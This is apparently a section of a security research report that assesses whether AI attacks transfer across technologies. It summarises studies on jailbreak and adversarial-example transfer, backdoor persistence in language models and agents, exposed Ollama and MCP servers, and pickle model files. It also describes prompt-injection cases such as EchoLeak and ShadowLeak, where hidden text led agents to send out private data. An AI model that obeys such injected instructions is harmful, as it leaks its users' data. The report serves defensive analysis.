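A defence that determined attackers can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues designed their layered defence to increase the resources an attack needs, not to stop every attack. On Llama, this defence cut the attack success rate within ten attempts from 47.7 to 11.7 per cent.

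The extra effort a defence demands of attackers has to be large enough to matter. PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a first success on Gemini from 13 to 46, which makes little difference to an automated attacker with unlimited access. If the attacker had to email the wholesaler, 46 strange messages would give the staff many more chances than 13 to notice and block the sender. The layered defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising the share from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. These requests were worded to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

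Attackers can avoid detection by practising on a different system, if their attacks also work on the target. Only 7 per cent of the jailbreaks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues tried them once on Llama with the same defence. The adapted pop-ups transferred much better, succeeding 84 to 95 per cent of the time on two other web agents. An attacker who can buy the same product as the victim does not need attacks that transfer between systems. They can practise on a private account until an attack works, then send the victim a single message.

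## Experiments that compare AI technologies

DSIT's claim that threats are "broadly similar" across AI technologies could mean that attackers have the same aims against every system, that the same mechanism works on different kinds of model, or that a single attack works on all of them. The first reading is true but uninformative, because attackers have the same aims when they target software with no AI in it, such as a payroll program.

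Experiments usually test the claims about mechanisms and attacks by measuring how often attacks built on one model also work on another. Most of the evidence concerns inputs that attackers send to deployed models, although the weaknesses come from training.

### Transfer between learning methods

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used five methods to train classifiers to recognise handwritten digits: a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes), a decision tree (which applies a series of yes-or-no tests) and nearest neighbours (which assigns the label of the most similar training images). They built adversarial examples for each classifier and counted how many the others misclassified.

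Examples built on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91 per cent of the time and the decision tree 87 per cent. The tree was the easiest target, with rates from 47 to 89 per cent depending on where the examples came from, while rates for the deep network, the hardest target, ranged from 0.8 to 38 per cent. When all five classifiers voted, up to 44 per cent of examples still fooled the majority.

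These figures come from one simple task, and the attacks were not equally strong. The attack on decision trees changed each image about a tenth as much as the others did, so the examples it produced were less likely to fool other types of model.

Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what method either company used. They sent 800 queries, trained a logistic regression on the answers and used this substitute to build adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier got 96 per cent of them wrong and Google's 89 per cent.

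### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when a substitute is good enough. If the target's error changes roughly in a straight line for small changes to the input, an attack of length ε built on the substitute raises that error by about

ε × *G* × cos θ

Here *G* measures how steeply the target's error rises as the input changes, and θ is the angle between the directions of input change that raise each of the two models' errors fastest. In a white-box attack the directions are identical, so cos θ is 1.

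In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 weights of equal size, an attacker who knew the weights could move the score by 2. If the attacker has only a substitute model, whose weights have the right sign for three quarters of the pixels, the changes to those pixels move the score by 1.5 in the intended direction and the rest move it back by 0.5, for a net change of 1. That is enough to change the answer for an image with a score of 0.8, but not for one with a score of 1.5. If the signs agreed for only half the pixels, the changes would cancel out and the score would stay the same.

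Simpler substitute models often work better, because an attack built on a complicated model may exploit a quirk that no other model has. Demontis and colleagues confirmed their account on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using models that ranged from logistic regressions to deep networks. Their account also covers data poisoning, so an attacker can use a substitute to prepare false training records too. These results are good evidence for a shared mechanism, because the same few quantities explain attacks on different applications and in different phases of the lifecycle.

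Attackers have more freedom in some applications than in others. Someone who alters malware has to keep it working, for example by adding only instructions that the computer never runs, whereas an image has no function to preserve.

The number of possible answers also affects how easily attacks transfer between models. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), attacks on image models transfer easily when any error will do, but rarely when they aim for one particular error. A malware detector has only two possible answers, so any error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants.

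### Transfer between language models

Jailbreaks can also transfer between models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used software to search for strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) report in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that the strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

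Those models are long out of date, but more recent ones also share weaknesses. After the late-2025 competition on prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5, but did so 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other vulnerable models. An attack that defeats strong safety training probably exploits a weakness that most models share. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the rates.

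Some attacks needed hardly any adapting. With only small changes of wording, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar pattern in the spring 2025 competition, where most attacks were specific to one model and one goal but a significant minority worked much more widely.

The success of other attacks varies sharply between models. In tests for *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks that combine images and text, one method worked on almost every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Both were particularly vulnerable to a different method, which worked less well on the open models. A developer who tested only the first method would have overestimated the safety of these two models.

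### Models with similar internal representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To compare the models' internal states, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models count as similar if their lists overlap a lot.

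When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Results varied for less similar pairs, but jailbreaks transferred between some of them too.

The team then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs the team tested, jailbreaks built on the retrained model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. The result also adds to the risk from model extraction, since even a rough copy can give an attacker a better model to practise on, and the owner would see only harmless questions.

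### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Every image they optimised worked on the model it was built for but had little or no effect on the others. Optimising one image against eight models at once did not make it transfer to other models, nor did choosing a target with the same underlying language model. The researchers had expected transfer because adversarial images transfer between classifiers and jailbreaks transfer between language models.

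Images built to attack one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. When two models differed only in some extra training data, an image built on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The score was about 87.5 per cent on the model used to build the image. For most targets, images built on eight near-copies of the target worked almost as well as a direct attack.

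*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Two networks can give the same output for every input while arranging their internal numbers differently, just as two maps can show the same town with one turned on its side. A change to the input then affects both networks equally, but a change to the internal numbers does so only if the arrangements match.

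If one arrangement is a random rotation of the other and there are *H* internal numbers, the size of the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(π*H*)) times that on the first. For 4,096 numbers that is 1.2 per cent, and the effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

In many vision-language models, a small component called an adapter converts the picture into internal numbers for the language model. Adapters differ in how they do this, so an optimised picture behaves more like a change to the internal numbers than like text. Gupta and colleagues tested this idea on text-only language models and found that changes to internal numbers did not transfer between independently developed models but did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. Text jailbreaks built on pairs of vision-language models transferred to others, though success rates ranged from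 0 to 100 per cent.

Later attacks on commercial models had more success with images. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), image jailbreaks built on an open model worked on average 17 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 30 per cent on Claude 3.5 and 35 per cent on Gemini 1.5. Making a model misdescribe a picture seems to be easier. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of altered images fooled Claude 3.5, although the model gave the description the attacker wanted for only 26 per cent.

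According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks transfer less well to commercial models because of how much those models differ from the attacker's substitute model. The same factor may explain a result in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), where images built on one model succeeded 84 per cent of the time on a closely related model and 32 per cent of the time on a model of another design. Transferring image jailbreaks is therefore difficult but possible.

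### Attacks that need a particular technology

Some attacks do not apply to certain systems. An attack that changes training labels, for example, requires supervised learning. A language model's pretraining has no separate labels to change, because the right answer is the next word of the text, so an attacker has to change the text itself. The ratings that people give in later training are closer to labels, and an attacker could falsify them.

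Prompt injection requires a model that follows instructions in text. If a fraud detector uses only amounts, dates and locations, an instruction that a criminal writes in the payment reference has no effect on it. But if the bank adds a language model to summarise suspicious payments for its analysts, the same instruction could distort the summary. The attacks that are possible therefore depend on a system's components, and one product may contain several technologies. A jailbreak also requires a model that its developer has trained to refuse some requests, which rules out nearly all classifiers.

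An injected sentence can accurately be described as an adversarial example, since in both cases the attacker's input produces a wrong output, but the description is too general to help a defender. Separating instructions from data does not protect a classifier that reads road signs, and adding random noise to pixels has no simple equivalent for an email.

### Why different models have the same weaknesses

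One likely cause is that developers normally train models to fit data, without considering attackers. Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the right answer, including faint ones that people do not notice and attackers can easily change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* attributes this view to a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the weakness comes more from the data than from the learning method. That would explain why a decision tree and a logistic regression can misclassify the same altered digit.

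Training image classifiers against attacks (adversarial training) makes them harder to attack directly, but it can also give them new weaknesses in common. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples built on adversarially trained classifiers cut accuracy to 27 per cent in ordinary classifiers and even lower in other adversarially trained ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better between models with overlapping training data. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) found that attacks on models that recognise activities from wearable sensors transferred well when the models shared a dataset and poorly when they did not. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) varied the overlap directly and found that sharing more training images correlated with higher attack success on pictures of clothing (0.32) but lower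 success on small colour photographs (−0.43). Sharing more classes correlated with higher success on both (0.82 and 0.66), so learning to distinguish the same classes may matter more than learning from the same images.

Large language models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggested overlapping web data as one cause but did not test this, and it did not study models under attack. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) showed that such similarity can almost vanish under a different assumption about how often independent models would agree.

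### Weaknesses that models inherit

The best-supported explanation for similarity between language models is that developers fine-tuned them from the same pretrained model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models were fine-tuned from which. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks built on a pretrained model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks built on unrelated models did.

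Models with shared ancestry usually also share training data, which makes the effects of the two hard to tell apart. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models pretrained on 25 different collections of data, with three training runs per collection that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each and measured how closely every pair of models matched in which prompts worked.

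| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Training two models on the same data in separate runs made little difference to whether the same jailbreaks worked on both, although the data did affect how often jailbreaks succeeded overall. The practical effect of ancestry was smaller than the correlations suggest. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model were 93 per cent as effective on a model trained on the same data in a separate run. Strong jailbreaks worked on nearly all the models, and ancestry mattered more for weaker ones.

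These were small models, with a billion parameters each and the same basic design. They were also trained to refuse using the same safety data, so the figure of 0.779 probably overstates how much unrelated commercial models have in common.

Models with the same brand name are not always closely related. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the weaknesses of different GPT models had correlations of around 0.9, but that Llama 3's weaknesses differed noticeably from Llama 2's.

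Descendants can inherit backdoors too, though less predictably. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fine-tuning sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes weakened it or left it intact, and sometimes redirected it to a different behaviour. Other results cover almost the whole range:

- In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), agents' backdoors still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on one benchmark and every time on another after fine-tuning on clean data.
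- In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model's backdoor fell to about 40 per cent after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.
- In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), conventional backdoors in image classifiers almost disappeared when researchers trained a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean images.

An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that a developer might turn into a programming agent. After clean training, the backdoor worked 20 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent if the researchers had first refined it to survive. Ordinary software flaws also spread from a model to the versions and applications built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one vulnerable model to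 24 fine-tuned versions and 82 hosted applications.

### How far the claim holds

The table below shows where researchers or attackers have succeeded with each family of attack. "Deployment" means the attack worked against a product or public service, including in tests by researchers. A dash means that none of the cited studies tested the combination, so it is not a sign of safety.

| Attack | Image classifier | Malware detector | Fraud model | Recommender | Language model | Agent |
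|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Deployment | Laboratory | — | — | Deployment | — |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Laboratory | Laboratory | — | — | Deployment | Laboratory |
| Prompt injection | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Laboratory | Deployment |
| Jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Deployment | Laboratory |
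| Model extraction | Laboratory | — | Laboratory | — | Deployment | — |
| Membership inference | Laboratory | — | — | — | Laboratory | — |

The adversarial examples entry for language models refers to altered pictures that commercial models misdescribed. The poisoning entry for malware detectors refers to the 2006 attack on software that generated worm signatures, and the one for language models refers to Microsoft's Tay. The extraction entry for fraud models refers to logistic regressions of the kind a fraud team might use, not a bank's actual detector. An agent is also exposed to most attacks on the language model inside it, even if no one has tested them on agents.

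DSIT's claim holds for attackers' aims. It also broadly holds for the mechanisms behind adversarial examples, poisoning, extraction and membership inference, which can affect any model that learns from data and answers queries. For fraud models and recommenders, this conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about how models learn. The claim fails for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which do not apply to most classifiers.

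The claim is weakest if it means that the same attack works on every AI technology. An altered photograph, for example, is not a valid input for a malware detector. Within one technology, a single attack can work on many models, but the number depends on how similar the models are and how well their developers have trained them to resist attacks.

A single set of baseline requirements for all AI systems is therefore reasonable, provided that the tests used to check them differ by technology. A requirement to test defences against adaptive attackers would suit every kind of system, because defences for classifiers and for language models have failed such tests in much the same way. Whether systems share a base model matters more for purchasing than for setting requirements. A company that buys a second chatbot as a backup gains little protection if both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model,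 so it should ask each supplier which base model it used.

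## Measurements of deployed systems and their software

Researchers estimate how many systems in use are open to attack by scanning the internet for AI systems, inspecting files on model-sharing sites and counting published flaws in the software that runs models. Most of the weaknesses they find concern the deployment and maintenance phases, and more are ordinary software flaws than flaws specific to AI.

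### Model servers that anyone can reach

Many companies and hobbyists run open language models on their own machines with Ollama, a program that requires no login by default. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company research team SentinelLABS, reports that Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but that changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet. Strangers may then be able to use the owner's computing power and list or delete the installed models.

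In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) used FOFA, a search engine that records which programs respond at internet addresses, to find public services that used any of 15 programs for running language models or building on them. As of 20 April 2025, FOFA listed 320,102 of these services, including 155,423 that used Ollama. In samples that the team checked by hand, an average of 2.8 per cent were false matches.

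The team sent requests without a password to every Ollama address on the list, and only 14.69 per cent responded. Some of the others had probably gone offline since FOFA recorded them. About 14 per cent revealed their software version or which models were running, but only 0.19 per cent, or some 300 servers, responded to a request to generate text. Addresses running other programs were much less likely to respond. Only 7 of the 37,242 running Open WebUI, a chat interface, did so.

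An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), reported that 80.47 per cent of sampled Ollama servers responded (309 of 384). The published version gives the same 309 responses but a sample of 877, which lowers the rate to 35.23 per cent. It then excludes 175 of the responses as identical, uninformative replies, which lowers the rate to 15.28 per cent. The first version's rate for open servers was over five times the rate the full scan later found.

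Counts also depend on how long a scan lasts. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days, but saw 36 per cent of them only once. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most sightings. That number is close to the 22,831 servers that responded to Hou and colleagues, and to the nearly 20,000 that the search engine Shodan listed in 2026. The number of Ollama servers that a stranger can reach at any one time is therefore probably in the low tens of thousands.

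SentinelLABS also reported that 48 per cent of the servers advertised "tool-calling", and called tool use without proper authentication the most severe risk it found. The label means only that a model can produce requests for tools; the owner may not have connected any. A scan cannot show whether anyone has misused an open server or whether it holds anything of value, and Hou and colleagues could not tell companies' servers from hobbyists'. Scans also miss private systems, such as a bank's fraud detector, and public systems whose software they do not detect.

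### What attackers try on decoy servers

Researchers can learn whether anyone attacks open servers by setting up decoys and recording what happens. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them, two on a commercial cloud service and two on a university network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

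Nearly 80 per cent of the requests only asked for the software version or details of the models. Another 56,063 asked a model to do something, but most of these prompts were simple sums, greetings or requests to repeat a word. The senders were probably checking that the server worked and how capable its model was. A much smaller number of requests showed what some of them wanted next:

| What the sender tried to do | Requests |
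|---|---|
| Download a model to the server | 3,832 |
| Reach files such as cloud credentials by giving a file path as a model name | 55 |
| Create a model under the name of a well-known one | 29 |
| Plant instructions that make a model ask for money in bitcoin | 27 |
| Obtain harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs | 19 |

The download requests came from only 45 addresses, and more than half named models that do not exist, presumably to test whether the server would carry out commands. Another 501 were for models altered so that they no longer refuse users' requests. Other senders tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or to make the model use tools that read and write files.

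Ordinary web servers face many of the same attacks. The intruders wanted free computing power, passwords and a way to run their own programs, which supports the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer simple tactics. But the decoys had no training process to poison and read no outside documents, so their records don't show how common data poisoning and prompt injection through documents are elsewhere.

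The totals also overstate the number of attackers. One address sent up to 63,690 requests to a decoy, and some of the traffic came from companies and researchers who scan the whole internet for legitimate reasons. Attackers are also interested in AI services other than Ollama. Elzer and colleagues cite another decoy, HIVE-AI, which imitated five AI services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and received 16,682 attack requests in 20 days.

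### Agent tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as a customer database search, and gives the model a description of each one. If the server has no login, an attacker can connect and use the tools directly, without having to mislead a model through prompt injection.

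Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines and sent each the message that normally opens an MCP session. They confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no authentication, 29 per cent used a fixed key or token, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth, which lets a user authorise one service to act on their account with another.

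Most of the open servers the team examined, which were selected at random, were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses. The 40.55 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of servers where an attack would cause harm, but an attack on a single server can cause serious harm.

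Servers that require a login can still be insecure. The team tested 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common, found on 96.6 per cent of the tested servers, were in the feature that lets new client programs register themselves automatically. But the team could test only servers that offered this feature and let an outsider complete the login, so it left out 316 with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected.

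*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested how tools behaved, on 414 MCP servers in July 2026. Its main result was that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, but some of those servers used keys or tokens instead. The tests also excluded servers that rejected the opening message for lack of authentication, which raises the percentage. In the one scan that counted servers offering tools with no credentials at all, 106 out of 464, or 23 per cent, did so.

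The permissions developers granted are more worrying. Across 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the host computer without authentication. A developer who includes such a tool for convenience makes the same design-phase mistake as the wholesaler that let its assistant read every mailbox. Padilla identified the tools from their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so it is unclear how many would have run an attacker's commands.

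Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. In one case, a tool for fetching web pages accepted any address, including an internal one from which cloud computers obtain their credentials. A request to that address took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that the server was trying to reach it. This is evidence of a likely weakness, but Padilla did not retrieve any credentials. One person did all the manual checking, and Padilla acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the results.

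Other researchers have examined published code instead of live servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries. They automatically analysed the servers from four of these registries and found 833 with exploitable vulnerabilities and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. This method can find flaws in tools that run only on a user's own computer, which internet scans cannot reach, but it also counts code that may not be in use.

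### Model files that can run code

Downloading a model can be as risky as leaving a server open. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can include calls to any Python function. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that downloads and starts a malicious program. The instruction runs as soon as an engineer loads the file, before the model has processed any input. This is an ordinary software vulnerability, unlike a backdoor hidden in a model's parameters.

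Safer formats such as SafeTensors hold a model's parameters and a description of them, but no executable code. Even so, *PickleBall* (2025) found pickle files in about 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. For 21 per cent of models, pickle was the only format available.

Newer projects seem to use the pickle format less. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of recently created, popular repositories, although the two samples differ too much to give a reliable trend. Old files also stay in use for years, and *PickleBall* found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising.

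Few of the files appear to be malicious. Hugging Face's own scanner had results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the *DITTO* sample and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The unsafe files make up about 0.2 per cent, but the true share of malicious files could be higher or lower, because a scanner can miss disguised code or flag harmless code. A third of the files were labelled "caution", which leaves the user to decide. The sample also excludes obscure repositories, where an attacker might find it easier to place a file.

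### Published flaws in AI software

A flaw reported in widely used software usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 catalogue entries for software used to build and run language models. Programs for training, optimising and serving models had the most, with an average of 7.3 per project. Training software had 67 entries across nine projects, mainly for errors in handling memory and other computing resources. Programs that prepare data had only 9, but a low count can mean that few people have looked for flaws.

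Most flaws in language-model software are conventional, according to *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026). The exceptions are flaws that an attacker exploits through the model. For example, an assistant might answer questions about a spreadsheet by writing a short program, which the surrounding software runs without checking. Anyone who can influence what the model writes can then run code on the server. Of the flaws that work through a model, 51.2 per cent were rated "critical" in severity, a much larger share than among other flaws in language-model software or flaws in conventional software.

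Tool software for agents also has mostly familiar problems. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed only 24 of the 119 CVE entries that seemed to concern MCP, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 let an attacker run commands or programs on the server, or reach files outside the tool's intended folder, and programmers have known how to prevent such errors for decades.

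These findings support Garraghan's argument that AI security is largely ordinary software security, but published flaws are an uneven sample. The catalogue covers flaws in products that people can download or buy, and is poorly suited to recording a weakness in one company's fraud detector or a model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks.

### One flaw copied between programs

Different products sometimes share the same bug. ZeroMQ is a library that passes messages between programs, and one of its Python functions treats each incoming message as a pickle and loads it. If the connection has no authentication, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs commands on the receiving computer.

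In 2024 the security company Oligo found this flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its language models. Meta quickly replaced pickle with a safer format. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* reports that Oligo then found the same or nearly identical code in four programs for running models: vLLM, SGLang, Modular Max and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* attributes this to developers copying code from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

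This is more direct evidence of a shared weakness than the transfer of jailbreaks between models, because anyone can compare the files. The flaw also does not depend on which model a company runs, so a company that served one model with vLLM and a backup model from another developer with SGLang could have had the same flaw in both systems.

Copying also makes repair harder. The maintainers of a shared library can fix it once, and each product that uses it can install the update. A copied file is not linked to the original, so Meta's fix did not repair the other programs.

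Oligo's findings do not show how many servers were at risk, because an attacker must first reach the connection, and a careful operator would keep it on an internal network. The severity is also open to dispute, since The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for the flaw in Meta's code, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about any study that compares flaws by their official ratings.

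### Patches, abandoned names and retired models

A developer's fix protects only the operators who install it. Hou and colleagues found many public AI services running on old web-server software, including 389 that used a version of nginx from 2018. This is weak evidence that operators neglected security fixes, because Linux distributors often add them to old software without changing its version number.

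Good figures on how long fixes take are scarce. Padilla found that some individual developers fixed a reported flaw within 24 hours, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned projects whose servers were still running. Measuring how soon operators install a fix would require checking the same servers repeatedly, but 41.6 per cent of the MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026 had disappeared three days later, including 9 of the 41 rated critical. Operators may have taken these servers down for good or moved them to new addresses with the flaws intact.

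Abandoned projects create a different risk. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from directories of MCP software and found that only 49.1 per cent were valid. The rest were unusable, for example because they were abandoned or were only placeholders. Many directories do not store the software but link to an account on a site like GitHub. Li and Gao point out that if a developer deletes or renames the account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put malicious code at the address the directory still lists.

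If a model-sharing site lets a new user take over a deleted author's name, a program that downloads the author's model by name would fetch the new user's file instead. Expired domains in image datasets create the same risk. An operator can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the model or by accepting only a file whose hash matches the original.

Poor logging is almost impossible to measure from outside. A scan can show that a server responds, but not whether its owner logs who has used it. Logs matter most after a mistake. The company with the exposed customer database, for example, would need complete logs to find out whether anyone had copied the data before the researchers found it.

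There is even less evidence on how organisations retire models. SentinelLABS found that Ollama servers on home and telecom networks held more models on average than those elsewhere but were less often running one, which suggests that people keep old models after they stop using them. Scans reveal little else. They cannot show whether the owner of a server that disappears has wiped it or only switched it off, leaving the model and its data on the disk.

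## Incident reports

A scan can find an exposed AI server, but learning what attackers have done to AI systems requires reports from victims, investigators and the people who found the flaws. Many published "incidents" are flaws that researchers demonstrated but nobody is known to have exploited, so counting them all can make attacks look more common than the evidence shows.

### The cases in the 2024 assessment

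The summary of DSIT's risk assessment mentions 23 case studies, but the table lists only 22. In five of the 22, people attacked a system for money, mischief or unknown reasons. Researchers or test teams were responsible for the other 17, and in five of those a company was testing its own product. One of the 17 was hardly an attack, since researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 language model in 2019 from information that OpenAI had published.

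The list is weak evidence that attacks are moving from controlled settings to systems in real use, although the assessment presents it as a sign of this. More than three quarters of the cases are tests or demonstrations, and the team acknowledged elsewhere that suitable real cases were scarce.

The largest loss was in Shanghai, where two people bypassed the face recognition that protected a local government tax system. They hijacked the camera feed so that the system received false video instead of live video of the person logging in. This let them impersonate other people and issue invoices from a sham company to invented clients. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

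In California, a man obtained at least 3.4 million dollars in unemployment benefits by getting past identity checks run by the company ID.me. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfie that the system compared with the licence. In both this fraud and the Shanghai one, the face-matching model may well have given the right answer, but the wider system accepted false input, which came from the camera in Shanghai and the forged licence at ID.me.

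The PyTorch case had even less to do with machine learning. PyTorch is a widely used library for building AI models, and its preview version relied on a component called torchtriton. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. For five days, the standard installer fetched this package instead of the real one. The malicious package collected confidential data from Linux computers. PyTorch's developers removed the dependency on torchtriton and renamed the component.

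Only the other two real cases concern what a model learns. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In the other, somebody flooded VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples of malware, with altered copies of one family of ransomware, some of which didn't run. The altered copies could have misled a malware detector trained on them, but the assessment doesn't identify who uploaded them or any detector that was affected.

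### Newer cases

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show four ways into an AI system: hidden instructions, a compromised software package, an unprotected service and stolen credentials. The table classifies each weakness by DSIT's test of whether it would exist without AI.

| Case | Phase where the weakness arose | Kind of weakness | Attack or demonstration | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Design | Both | Demonstration | Aim Security |
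| Cline, January and February 2026 | Design | Both | Attack | Adnan Khan (the flaw) |
| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | Development | Software | Attack | Users of the package |
| Open LiteLLM servers, September 2026 | Development and deployment | Software | Demonstration | Wiz |
| LiteLLM release, October 2026 | Design and maintenance | Software | Attack | LiteLLM |

Three of the five involve LiteLLM, a free program that lets software use more than 100 language models through one interface. It attracts attackers because it is popular and its users often store the keys to several AI services in it. These cases therefore show how such attacks unfold, but not how they are distributed across the industry.

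### Hidden instructions

In EchoLeak, the model followed instructions in text it had retrieved, which is a weakness specific to AI. Copilot's broad access to documents and its ability to send requests out are ordinary design weaknesses. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. The subtitle of an academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its type. The product was real, but there were no known victims. Microsoft hosts Copilot itself, so it could fix the flaw without waiting for customers to install anything.

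A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack used text invisible to human readers to instruct the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it by early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

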